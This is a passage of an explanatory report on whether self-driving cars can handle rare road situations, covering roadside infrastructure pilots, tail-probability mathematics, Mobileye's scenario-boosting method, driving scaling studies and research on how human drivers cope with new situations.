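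*工信部：深入推进“车路云一体化”生产准入和通行试点* (郭, 2026) reports that the 20 pilot cities had installed more than 60,000 sets of equipment, serving over 100,000 vehicles, by July 2026. If both totals are near the stated minimum, there are fewer than two vehicles for each set. TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) estimates that only about 4 per cent of vehicles had the necessary radio link in 2025. With so few equipped cars, cities get little benefit from the roads, and carmakers have little reason to install the link while few roads use it.

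The most detailed account of the results is *2025车路云一体化年终总结* (拾元, 2025), a Chinese trade review based on interviews with ten people who run or study the projects. Wuxi's project covers 5,000 kilometres of road and connects more than 4,000 sets of traffic lights. Its contractor reports 17 per cent more traffic capacity at peak times and 12 minutes less congestion on the main stretches. These gains help every driver, but they probably come mostly from better control of the lights, and they don't show that driverless cars handle edge cases better. A Beijing trial came closer to showing this. Cars that used roadside data for emergency braking avoided obstacles 100 per cent of the time, though the review doesn't give the number of attempts.

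Yao Danya, a Tsinghua professor, told the same review that roadside data isn't yet accurate or stable enough to control a car directly. The relevant standard allows a position error of at most half a metre and requires detection of at least 99 per cent of objects, but bad weather and poor installation can reduce the data's quality. Mobile connections can also be too slow when many cars request data at once. Upkeep for a medium-sized pilot costs tens of millions of yuan a year, mostly from public funds, and some cities have paused their projects.

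Extra sensors also help with only part of the problem. Another view of the open lane wouldn't have shown the Waymo on Interstate 280 that officers had closed the road.

### Events that send no message

An officer could supply that information directly. When the officer switched on a traffic-break signal, the patrol car might broadcast a standard message telling every car behind it to wait. Ng proposed something similar in 2016, and it would have suited the Interstate 280 incident very well. But it would work reliably only if every patrol car carried the device and every officer remembered to use it. Templeton adds that many people, including civilians, redirect traffic, and a passer-by at a crash won't have such a device.

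Messages also create a new way to interfere with cars. Anyone who can publish a false closure can make a car stop or turn off the road where they choose. Caltrans lets only authorized users enter closures, but that restriction becomes harder to enforce once thousands of officers and contractors can broadcast from the roadside.

In many edge cases, nobody is in a position to warn cars in advance. Examples include a softball that a child is chasing and the man who ran into a San Francisco street with a firework. A roadside sensor might detect either one slightly sooner than the car would.

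### How much of the tail could this remove?

There doesn't seem to be a good count of edge cases by cause, so any estimate of the share caused by work zones is a guess. Work zones account for a little over 2 per cent of American road deaths, which suggests the share is small. But those deaths mostly involve human drivers, who handle cones much more easily than software does. Planned events such as marathons and street festivals add to the total. The Volpe Center expected to have formats for incidents and weather ready in autumn 2026.

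At a reasonable guess, accurate notice of planned works and events could make between a tenth and a quarter of a robotaxi's edge cases predictable. On freeways the share might be more than half, because many other causes of edge cases are absent there. Transmitters in police cars and fire engines could perhaps raise the overall figure to a third. The number of different kinds of edge case would fall by a much smaller proportion, because roadworks account for only a few kinds.

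These figures assume that local authorities keep good records and that the car checks them. A car meant to drive anywhere would still come across village road crews with a few cones and no phone signal.

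## Can rare situations be learned from data?

Even with accurate notice of roadworks and events, a car would have to handle most rare situations by itself. The simplest way for a company to prepare it is to keep collecting driving data until the software has learned from nearly every kind. This can work only if new kinds of situation stop turning up reasonably soon and the software can learn each kind from a modest number of examples.

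### How quickly new situations run out

Suppose a fleet meets one odd event every 10,000 miles, so its log for the first 200,000 miles has 20 entries:

| Kind of event | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Debris in the lane | 7 |
| Officer directing traffic | 5 |
| Dead traffic light | 3 |
| Loose dog | 2 |
| Parade | 1 |
| Flooded dip | 1 |
| Escaped horse | 1 |

The Good-Turing estimate, a method from the wartime codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good, gives the chance that the next entry will be of a new kind. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of entries. Here that is 3/20, or 15 per cent. If one entry were removed at random, there would be a 3 in 20 chance that the rest of the log had no other of its kind. The next entry is in much the same position as the removed one, so it has about the same chance of being new.

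How fast the chance falls depends on how the kinds are distributed. In a Zipf distribution, the probability of the $i$-th most common kind is proportional to a power of its rank:

$$p_i \propto i^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta > 1$$

A smaller $\beta$ means a heavier tail, so rare kinds make up more of the total. The tenth most common kind occurs a hundredth as often as the most common one when $\beta = 2$, and about an eighteenth as often when $\beta = 1.25$.

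After $n$ odd events, a fleet has probably met most of the kinds whose probability is above $1/n$ and missed most of the others. The chance that the next odd event is of a new kind is the sum of the missed kinds' probabilities, which shrinks in proportion to $n^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}$. The table applies this to the invented log, starting from 15 per cent in both cases.

| Miles driven | Odd events | Chance the next is new, $\beta = 2$ | Chance the next is new, $\beta = 1.25$ |
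|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 20 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 million | 200 | 4.7% | 9.5% |
| 20 million | 2,000 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| 200 million | 20,000 | 0.5% | 3.8% |

Waymo's driverless cars have driven a little more than the distance in the last row. After that distance, a fleet would meet a new kind of event about every 2 million miles with the lighter tail and about every 265,000 miles with the heavier one.

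There seems to be no published measurement of $\beta$ for driving, and its value would depend on how finely someone sorts the events. A loose dog and a loose dog trailing a lead could count as one kind of event or two. If every detail creates a new kind, there will always be more kinds to find. A sensible rule is to separate events only when the car should respond to them differently, but applying that rule already requires some understanding of the events.

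### When fixing every failure barely helps

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) compares two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. One car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The other faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once every 100 billion miles.

A billion miles of testing produces about 1,000 surprises for either car. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, engineers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, engineers see only about 1 per cent of them, and fixing every one they see increases the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

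Both cars have the same failure rate before the fixes, but their Good-Turing estimates differ. The estimated chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is close to zero for the car with 100 kinds and about 99 per cent for the other. A company could therefore learn a good deal by tracking how many of its latest failures are unlike any earlier ones.

Koopman calls this problem the heavy tail ceiling. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that test-driving a car and fixing each failure may never make it acceptably safe, and that the car also needs a way to detect surprises. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), by Koopman and Wagner, adds that finding enough of the unknown hazards could cost too much.

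The example is deliberately extreme, because all the kinds on each list are equally rare. Real failures probably range from fairly common to extremely rare. If so, a company would fix the common ones first and make good progress for some years before progress slowed. By 2026 Koopman thought that catching enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable was "easily a decade away", if it was possible at all.

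### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng argued in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) that the essential problem is the rarity of dangerous events, not the shape of the tail. Even a single kind of dangerous event is hard to learn if it is rare enough, because the data consists almost entirely of ordinary driving.

A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the training software uses a batch of examples to estimate the gradient, which shows how to change the network's internal settings, or parameters, to reduce its errors. Liu and Feng consider a task in which ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average. The contributions of individual examples still vary, which makes the estimate noisier.

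If a fraction $p$ of the events in the data are dangerous, then under some simplifying assumptions, a gradient estimated from all the data has at least $1/p$ times the variance of one estimated from the dangerous events alone. If one event in a million is dangerous, the variance is at least a million times as large. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential because they measure rarity by the number of zeros in $1/p$.

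The assumption about ordinary examples fits the paper's application, which was training simulated drivers to create dangerous situations for a car under test. It fits a car's general skills less well, because ordinary driving teaches a network to recognize pedestrians and judge braking distances, which are both useful in an emergency.

Liu and Feng add that existing methods for rebalancing training data usually handle imbalances of less than 1,000 to one, but those in safety-critical driving often exceed a million to one. The problem also grows as a car improves, since a safer car has fewer dangerous events to learn from.

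### Signal and noise

In May 2026, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, two senior figures at Mobileye, published a more pessimistic result in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*. They use artificial data in which 90 per cent of examples are of one common type with two equally correct answers. These examples represent situations in which a driver could reasonably merge now or wait for the next gap, but the recording shows only one choice. The other 10 per cent consists of many rare cases, each with a single correct answer, whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution. A small network learns from these examples one at a time by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting parameters in small steps.

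The derivation asks when the network can learn one rare case with probability $p$:

1. In $T$ training steps, the case comes up about $pT$ times. Each time, it pushes the relevant part of the network in the same direction, so the signal is about $pT$.
2. The common examples come up far more often. Their answers are coin flips, so they push the network back and forth at random. Random pushes mostly cancel, and after $T$ of them the network has drifted by about $\sqrt{T}$.
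3. The network's input has $d$ dimensions, and each random push spreads across all of them. Only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of it falls in the direction that matters for the rare case, so the noise is about $\sqrt{T/d}$.
4. To learn the case reliably, the network needs a signal at least about as large as the noise.

$$\frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}} = p\sqrt{Td} \gtrsim 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \gtrsim \frac{1}{d\,p^2}$$

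Suppose $d$ is 1,000 and the case makes up one example in a million. The network would need about a billion examples, including roughly 1,000 of that case. If the case were ten times rarer, the network would need 100 times as much data. For cases more common than one example in $d$, the noise matters less than the wait for the case to appear.

This agrees with Liu and Feng's result. If engineers could train on the rare case without noise from common examples, they would need only about $1/p$ examples, which is enough driving to record the case. The noise adds roughly another factor of $1/p$, reduced by $d$.

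### The cost of halving what is left

The next step goes from one case to the whole tail. Let $\varepsilon$ be the unlearned share, meaning the total probability of all the cases still too rare for the network to have learned. If it has learned the $i$ most common rare cases, then $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $i^{1-\beta}$, and the next case has a probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$. Combining the two gives

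$$p \propto \varepsilon^{\beta/(\beta-1)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \propto \frac{1}{d\,\varepsilon^{2\beta/(\beta-1)}}$$

With $\beta = 2$, the power of $\varepsilon$ is 4, so halving the unlearned share takes $2^4$, or 16, times as much data. With $\beta = 1.25$, the power is 10, and halving it takes $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as much. The table compares this with the data needed just to encounter the cases.

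| Tail exponent $\beta$ | Data needed to halve the share never met | Data needed to halve the share not learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1.25 | 32 times | 1,024 times |

A heavy tail is therefore expensive even for a perfect learner, and in this model the noise squares the cost.

### What the derivation assumes

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's model doesn't establish their conclusion that heavy tails and ambiguous answers create "fundamental information-theoretic limits". In that model, each rare case has one correct answer, so a program that memorized every example would learn each case the first time it came up. The figures in the middle column apply to that program. Those in the right-hand column are higher because of the training method, which engineers can change. For example, *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (2025) reports that a different training method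 improves faster with scale than SGD.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's most important assumption for driving is that the answers to rare cases can be arbitrary. They suggest choosing each answer independently at random, so learning one gives no information about the others.

If rare cases have something in common, a network could need far less data to learn from them. Suppose 1,000 cases each have a probability of one in a billion, and the same lesson can be learned from each. Together they make up one in a million examples. Because the amount of data needed grows as $1/p^2$, the network could learn the lesson with a millionth of the data it would need for any one of the cases alone.

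Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain and no construction zones. The same correction could help with both a child in a yellow raincoat and a road worker in a high-visibility vest, even though a list of edge cases might list them separately.

Similar scenes can also call for opposite behaviour, as with the person holding a stop sign on a fixed or a loose pole. Grouping those two scenes would teach the car the wrong lesson. By contrast, the traffic break on Interstate 280, a fire engine parked across a road and a worker raising a hand look quite different but serve the same purpose. In each case somebody in charge has closed the road, and drivers should wait until it reopens.

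A sceptic such as Marcus would doubt that a network trained on driving can find that connection. Supporters of learned systems think it can, given enough varied data. The derivation isn't evidence for either side, because it rests on the assumption that there is no connection.

### The exponent from language models

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also cite the scaling law from a real system, DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. A scaling law is a formula for how a model's error falls as its size or training data grows. They state that error falls as $T^{-\alpha}$, where $T$ is the amount of training data and $\alpha$ is below 0.1. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, cutting the error to a hundredth would take $10^{20}$ times as much data.

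The Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), reports larger exponents:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the amount of training text. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later reconstructed 240 of the original paper's results from one of its charts. They found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and estimated the data exponent at 0.366.

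| Data exponent | Source | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | 1,024 times | $10^{20}$ times |
| 0.28 | Chinchilla paper | 12 times | 14 million times |
| 0.366 | Besiroglu and colleagues | 7 times | 300,000 times |

The mismatch may come from an earlier study of language models by Kaplan and colleagues (2020). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the two studies fitted different formulas, so their exponents differ.

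This weakens the link between the derivation and practice. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that $\beta = 1.25$ gives an exponent of 0.1, which they consider consistent with experience with real models. Their formula gives 0.28 only if $\beta$ is about 2.3, which means a much lighter tail.

But the practical conclusion still partly holds, since few companies could collect even 300,000 times more driving data. The exponents also apply only to the part of the loss above 1.69, and no amount of data can reduce the loss below that. Such long extrapolations are also unreliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula's predictions for larger training runs got worse the further those runs were from the ones used to fit it.

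### Scaling studies on driving

Language is only a rough guide to driving, and two studies from 2025 measured driving directly. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) trained a network at NVIDIA on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. The network predicted the car's path from a camera image, and the researchers measured the distance between its predicted position three seconds ahead and the human driver's actual position.

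As the data grew, the error fell steadily toward a floor, with an exponent of about 0.4. The researchers estimated that improving on the 8,192-hour result by 1 per cent would take about 4,000 more hours, 3 per cent would take 29,000, and 5 per cent would take 273,000. On their fitted curve, even unlimited data would reduce the error by only about 7 per cent. These estimates may be too optimistic, because when the researchers fitted curves to the smaller datasets, they predicted that about 4,800 hours would be enough to reach an accuracy that took 8,192.

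The floor was partly due to the network's small size. A larger network reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours of data, 63 per cent less. For lane changes, which made up only 3 per cent of the data, it needed 78 per cent less. The small network had improved unusually slowly on lane changes, which looked like a shortage of examples but was partly due to its limited capacity.

The driving improved much less than the predictions did. In a simulator, the car's average distance before leaving the road stopped increasing at around one kilometre, after 256 hours of training data. Naumann and colleagues partly blame imitation learning's tendency to drift into unfamiliar situations. But they tested only two highway scenarios.

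Waymo's researchers got a more encouraging result. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of human driving to train 84 models that predict how the car and other road users will move. They increased model size and data together. The loss fell as a power of the total computation, and so did failures in simulated driving on scenes chosen to be interesting and varied.

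Differences in inputs and scoring could explain why Waymo's simulated driving kept improving. Its models received a ready-made description of the road and the other road users, while NVIDIA's had to work from images. Waymo also counted a run as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. A car that waited too long therefore counted the same as one that crashed, so the result doesn't show how quickly crashes become rarer.

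Waymo's curve also leveled off toward a floor. Baniodeh and colleagues couldn't tell whether the floor reflected real unpredictability on the road or limits of the study, such as repeated use of the same data. They found that, for a given amount of computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so it used more data for its size. They suggest that driving models need the extra data to learn less common ways of driving. That explanation would fit a heavy tail, but they didn't test it.

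Both studies show that more data helps with driving in general. They provide little evidence about rare situations, because neither measured performance on kinds of situations that were missing from the training data.

### Searching for kinds of failure

In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) imagine a motorcyclist lying in the road after a fall. If such scenes have probability $p$, failing at every one of them adds only about $p$ to a car's average error. Ordinary training reduces average error, so it does little to correct this failure. Mobileye's remedy is to look for kinds of failure and train on many examples of each.

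They propose a different objective, called scenario boosting:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_s\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim G(s)}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\right]$$

$s$ is a scenario that someone can name in words, and $G(s)$ is a source of varied examples of it, each with an input $x$ and a correct answer $y$. The expression after "max" is the average error $\ell$ of the network $f_\theta$ within that scenario. The search finds the scenario with the highest average error, and training then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce that error. Averaging within a scenario helps avoid a problem with older boosting methods, which concentrate on the worst individual examples and so can learn from mislabelled images.

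An AI agent called Meteor, built on a vision-language model, carries out the search:

1. Meteor analyses a failure and proposes a cause in words. In one example, the network seems to need a visible head, torso and legs to recognize a person.
2. It turns the idea into searches, such as "torso visible, no legs", and runs them on millions of hours of indexed driving.
3. It tests the network on the results. If the error is much higher than average, it accepts the idea. Otherwise, the failure was probably a one-off.
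4. It adds the examples to the training data. When there are too few, a simulator called Genario creates more and varies the weather, light and position of objects.

Meteor raises the derivation's $p$ during training, so a case that makes up one in a million recorded examples might make up one in a hundred training examples. In the best case, this removes the penalty for noise, and a company needs only enough driving to record the case. With $\beta = 1.25$, halving the unlearned share would then take 32 times the data instead of 1,024 times. Synthetic examples could further reduce the amount of driving data needed.

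The evidence for Meteor itself is limited. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua show examples of what it finds, as does Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), but neither gives failure rates before and after training.

Other work supports the general approach. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that adding rare scenarios worked better than adding random ones, according to a summary in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026). University of Michigan Engineering (2026) reports a 90 per cent improvement in a vehicle's safety performance at a test facility after researchers made better use of simulated near misses alongside failures. Near misses are more common than crashes and probably share many of their causes, so using them is another way to raise $p$.

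Targeted training can also fail. Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired report that a school district tried, without success, to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. A stopped school bus is as easy to identify as almost any scenario, and people set out to provide examples of it. Koopman suspects that bad behaviour is hard to remove from end-to-end models once they have learned it.

Scenario boosting also depends on the shared structure that the derivation leaves out. Finding more pedestrians with hidden legs helps because they all require the same answer. If each rare case had its own arbitrary answer, grouping many of them under one name would be useless. Mobileye's argument for why the tail is hard assumes such arbitrary answers, so scenario boosting works only to the extent that this assumption is wrong.

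Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say the tail of rare situations is huge but "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools". Koopman thinks the number of edge cases is effectively infinite. Mobileye narrows the disagreement by excluding "black swans", which are combinations so unusual that nobody can realistically train for them. A car may still meet one.

Most of Mobileye's worked examples also involve detecting things, such as partly hidden people and low obstacles, and the correct answer in such cases is usually easy to check. To identify the failure on Interstate 280, Meteor's vision-language model would have to recognize that the officers had closed a road that looked open.

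### Which position the mathematics helps

The mathematics is clearest as an argument against relying only on more of the same driving data. If the distribution of driving situations has a heavy tail, each improvement requires many times more data than the last, even for a learner that remembers everything. This supports the claim that nobody can gather examples of every rare situation, but it doesn't show that a car needs general intelligence to handle the situations missing from its data.

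Liu and Feng list three remedies that can be combined. The first is to train on more examples of rare events, as Mobileye proposes. The second is to reduce the number of dangerous events, perhaps with formal safety rules or roadside sensors. The third is better generalization and reasoning, which they connect with the development of artificial general intelligence. They note that people typically learn to drive in under 100 hours.

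Restricting the operating domain also helps, because each type of road that engineers exclude removes rare cases that a car meant to drive everywhere would need a great deal of data to learn.

The case for borrowing general knowledge from vision-language models probably gains most. A model that already groups a row of patrol cars with other signs of a closed road can learn from all of them at once, and the saving grows with the square of the number of equally rare cases it can combine. Meteor, for example, uses a vision-language model to work out what different failures have in common.

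## Do human drivers use general reasoning in new situations?

People learn to drive in far too few hours to practise most rare situations. The usual explanation for how they handle these situations is that they understand what they see. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that a 16-year-old just out of driver's education has a "superpower", the ability to reason through a situation they have never seen. The argument that safe self-driving requires general understanding depends on this psychological claim, which researchers can test.

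One of the two main accounts of human driving is that it is mostly automatic skill, plus a habit of slowing down when something is surprising. The other is that in rare moments drivers reason about causes, purposes and what other people have in mind. The accounts lead to different predictions about scenes that look alike but mean different things, such as Koopman's example of a person holding a stop sign on a fixed or a loose pole. A driver who merely slows when surprised should treat the two scenes the same way.

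### Driving on autopilot

In *Does Familiarity breed inattention?*, Charlton and Starkey (2012) recruited 29 people to drive a simulated rural road in New Zealand in 20 sessions over three months. By the fifth or sixth session, some said unprompted that they were "zoning out" or "going on autopilot".

In three sessions the researchers changed the road without warning. Nobody noticed that a large farm silo had disappeared, and at most one driver per session noticed that a direction sign was now in German. But 92 per cent noticed a missing centre line in the last of these sessions, up from 83 per cent in the first. The researchers also asked the drivers to report every Volkswagen Beetle. They spotted the cars from about 44 metres away in the fifth session and from more than 140 metres in the tenth, although by then many felt they were hardly paying attention.

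Charlton and Starkey explain this with a "tandem model". An unconscious process compares the road with memories of earlier drives and can do most of the driving while they match, with a conscious process doing more when they don't. In two sessions, the researchers replaced the scenery and removed the landmarks but kept every bend, and drivers rated the road at least as difficult as on their first day. Driving through roadworks also felt harder.

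This is good evidence that routine driving takes little reasoning. It is less clear what the conscious process does when it takes over, since drivers may only be paying closer attention. Practice also made the drivers worse at noticing some new things, which they must do before they can reason about them. Only 21 per cent reported an added pedestrian warning sign in the second-last session, compared with 63 per cent of people who drove the road in a single session. *Route familiarity breeds inattention* found that drivers on a familiar route were slower to notice pedestrians heading for the road, and that the difference disappeared when the researchers made them focus on driving.

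### Learning to recognize hazards

Olson's 16-year-old can already reason about most everyday matters, but new drivers crash often. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* reports that people licensed at 16 had 26 crashes per 1,000 drivers in their first two months and about 130 in their first year. For people licensed at 18, the figures were 41 and 180. The younger group had also done better on the driving test, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of age.

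Crash rates are highest when people first drive alone, then fall quickly for about six months and more slowly afterwards, according to *Learning to Drive Safely*. General reasoning ability changes little in six months, so something else must explain most of the improvement. *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?* (Day, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) followed new drivers through this period and identified three possible reasons: greater skill, changes in thrill-seeking, and changes in how they felt about their status as drivers.

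Part of the skill is hazard perception, the ability to anticipate dangerous driving situations. In a typical test, people watch video clips filmed from a driver's viewpoint and click on any road user about to force the driver to slow down or change course. Their score is their average response time. *The effects of orally ingested Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol on drivers' hazard perception*, which used such a test, notes that scores on an earlier 30-clip version predicted how often people braked hard in everyday driving.

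New drivers often see a hazard as early as experienced drivers but take longer to respond, according to research reviewed in *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response*. They probably need more time to judge how dangerous it is. People can improve at this with training. *Hazard Perception and Prediction test* cites an estimate that adding a hazard-perception test to British licensing reduced crashes other than those at low speed.

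The softball rolling into the street in Levy and Murnane's example is a hazard of this kind. An experienced driver probably brakes because they recognize a familiar pattern, without reasoning it through at the time. Recognizing the pattern still depends on knowledge about children, but software might also learn it from examples.

Conventional driver education has a much weaker record. *Learning to Drive Safely* reports that many evaluations found no safety benefit from it, but that substantial evidence supports graduated licensing, which limits new drivers' exposure to risk. Graduated licensing is similar to a self-driving car's restricted operating domain. However, new drivers probably crash mostly in ordinary traffic, so the rapid improvement in their crash rates is only weak evidence about how anyone handles a parade or a traffic break.

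### Intelligence, age and dementia

If drivers rely on general reasoning, people who reason better should crash less. *Intelligence in early adulthood and subsequent risk of unintentional injury* (Whitley, Batty and colleagues, 2010) followed 1.1 million Swedish men for an average of 24 years after an IQ test. Each standard deviation (about 15 points) of lower IQ was associated with a 25 per cent higher risk of hospital admission for a road accident, after adjustment for other factors.

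The link is real, but it isn't specific to driving. The corresponding increases were 53 per cent for poisoning, 36 per cent for fire and 17 per cent for falls. Some of the men injured on the road may have been passengers or pedestrians.

A much smaller study, *Working Memory Development and Motor Vehicle Crashes in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Winston and colleagues, 2019), surveyed 84 drivers with an average age of 20, of whom 25 reported at least one crash. Crashes had almost no correlation with IQ, but drivers with better working memory, the capacity to hold and update information while using it, reported fewer crashes (a correlation of −0.32). The clearest difference was that drivers who crashed had tended to fall behind their peers in working memory during adolescence.

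With only 84 drivers, the study can't rule out a modest link with IQ. Working memory is also useful under both accounts, because it helps people reason through a problem and keep track of speed, mirrors and a talkative passenger.

Attention is one likely source of trouble for older drivers. Saryazdi, Bak and Campos note in *Inattentional Blindness During Driving in Younger and Older Adults* (2019) that in earlier computer-based studies, older people missed unexpected objects more often than younger people did.

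Dementia provides a rough natural experiment because different forms damage different abilities first. *Driving Assessment for Persons with Dementia* describes a study in which 57.5 per cent of people with Alzheimer's disease failed a road test, compared with 50 per cent of those with frontotemporal dementia and 11 per cent of healthy people. Common errors included drifting in the lane and failing to check the blind spot, which have more to do with attention and spatial skill than with understanding unusual events.

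Accident records give a different ranking. In *Comparing the driving behaviours of individuals with frontotemporal lobar degeneration*, 21 of 28 patients with frontotemporal disease had caused an accident since the disease began, and their odds of causing one were about ten times those of Alzheimer's patients. Many ignored signs and signals. Frontotemporal disease often weakens judgement and self-control, so some of these patients may have driven better with an examiner beside them than alone.

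The most relevant form of dementia here is semantic dementia, which *Semantic dementia* describes as a progressive loss of "learned knowledge about the world". In the early stages, patients can forget what road signs mean but still learn a route normally, while Alzheimer's patients tend to show the opposite pattern. Finding the way and knowing what things mean are therefore partly separate abilities. A simulator study of how people with semantic dementia respond to a blocked street would be useful.

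### Careful driving from a simple rule

A driver can behave cautiously without much broad knowledge if they respond well to uncertainty. Engström, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, a study led from Waymo, built a mathematical model of this using active inference, a framework from neuroscience. The simulated driver compares possible plans and chooses the one with the lowest expected free energy, $G$:

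$$G(\text{plan}) = -(\text{pragmatic value} + \text{epistemic value})$$

Pragmatic value is higher when a plan is likely to bring about what the driver prefers, such as travelling near the speed limit, braking gently and hitting nobody. Epistemic value is the amount of information the plan should provide. If a clear view would settle a yes-or-no question, the expected information is the entropy of the driver's belief:

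$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the driver assigns to "yes". In the study's first scenario, a car approaches a parked bus at 10 metres per second, and a pedestrian may be hidden behind the bus. A clear view is worth about 0.72 bits if the driver thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a pedestrian, and nothing if the driver is certain that nobody is there.

| Chance given to a hidden pedestrian | Can the car move sideways? | What the simulated driver does |
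|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | Slows, sees past the bus after about 3 seconds, speeds up |
| 20% | Yes | Slows and edges left, sees past the bus after about 2 seconds, speeds up |
| 0% | No | Keeps its speed |
| 0% | Yes | Goes straight on without edging left |

The simulated driver slows because of the pragmatic part, since both a collision and hard braking score badly, and it moves left because of the epistemic part, without any rule written for buses. The same principle reproduced how people divide their attention between the road and a phone. When Engström and colleagues narrowed the lane from 3 metres to 2.5, the simulated driver slowed down and looked away from the road for shorter periods.

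Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, extended the approach to emergencies. Their model adds up surprise as events depart from what the driver wants and expects, and makes a new plan when the total reaches a threshold. This makes it possible to time responses when a danger has no obvious starting point. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) proposes timing them from the moment the first surprising evidence appears.

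The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match how people respond when a car ahead brakes suddenly and when an oncoming car crosses into their lane. They then tested it, with the same settings, on a third scenario, in which a car turns right into the driver's path without giving way. They ran 96 simulations of each of two versions of this scenario and compared them with the responses of 26 people. The model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of people's, and both the model and the people crashed often in the same version.

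### What the models leave out

In the bus scenario, the researchers supplied the 20 per cent themselves. A real driver has to form that belief, perhaps from knowing that passengers cross the road after getting off a bus. The model explains how a belief leads to caution, but much of what people call common sense goes into forming the belief. Engström and colleagues compare the falsely certain driver to a novice who hasn't yet learned how often such things happen.

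Schumann and colleagues also built human knowledge into the emergency model by coding the relevant traffic norms separately for each scenario, such as the expectation that cars stay in their lane. The other car never reacted to the simulated driver. Removing the model's epistemic (information-seeking) part made almost no difference in these emergencies, so its success isn't strong evidence for information-seeking in particular.

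Other omissions may matter less. Engström and colleagues did not model habits, although experienced drivers rely on them heavily. *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (2026) notes that earlier models of this kind ignored emotion.

The traffic break on Interstate 280 illustrates the main gap. A model that checked only whether the open lane hid an obstacle would rate the lane safer when the view was clear, and the car might go. The car would wait only if someone had already added police closures to the possibilities the model checks, which brings back the problem of listing edge cases in advance.

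### Split-second conflicts and slow puzzles

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of rare situation as one. In some, such as when a car swerves into the driver's lane, the driver has a few seconds at most before a crash, but in others, such as when a fire engine blocks the street, they can usually stop and think.

In one of Schumann and colleagues' simulations, the driver takes 1.4 seconds to respond after the car ahead brakes: 0.6 to detect the change, 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise to change plan, and 0.2 to move a foot to the brake. In such a split-second conflict, the driver has no time to wonder why the other car braked. People respond sooner when a danger develops faster, so their reaction time isn't fixed. *Knowing When to Move* (2026) cites evidence that a benchmark with a fixed reaction time braked later than human drivers did in real near misses.

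People also fail at many of these conflicts. Most participants in a simulator crashed when an oncoming car headed at them at a shallow angle. Schumann and colleagues' model crashed in 82 per cent of its runs there, but in only 52 per cent when it could consider ten times as many plans. In the right-turn scenario, about a tenth of the people facing a car that never slowed down crashed without visibly reacting. The model avoided nearly every crash in this scenario when the researchers removed its assumption that other drivers follow the rules.

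A car could therefore do better than people in split-second conflicts by reacting sooner and comparing more plans, without understanding more than they do. But a fast reaction alone isn't enough. In one version of the oncoming-car scenario, a model that reacted immediately braked to a halt and then couldn't move out of the way.

General reasoning could help most with slow puzzles, but there is much less evidence about them because most of these experiments measure responses over a few seconds. On Interstate 280, the human drivers in the front row may have waited because they understood why the officers had stopped them, or simply out of a habit of staying behind police cars. Brachman and Levesque's idea that people first look for a quick explanation fits such scenes well, but it needs testing on drivers.

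### An experiment that could decide

People seem to handle split-second conflicts with fast, trained responses, and often do so badly. This evidence favours the view that narrow engineering can be enough. It remains plausible that drivers need general understanding for slow puzzles. These puzzles also suit the vision-language models that companies are adding to cars, because the models' delay matters little once a car has stopped.

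A simulator study could test the two accounts with pairs of unfamiliar scenes that look alike and are equally surprising but require different actions. Half of the drivers would also have to remember a changing string of digits, which should disrupt reasoning more than automatic skill. There are three likely results:

- If drivers only slow down when surprised, they will treat both scenes in a pair the same way, with or without the digits.
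- If they recognize learned patterns, they will tell the scenes apart, and the digits will make little difference.
- If they reason, they will tell the scenes apart, but noticeably less well while remembering the digits.

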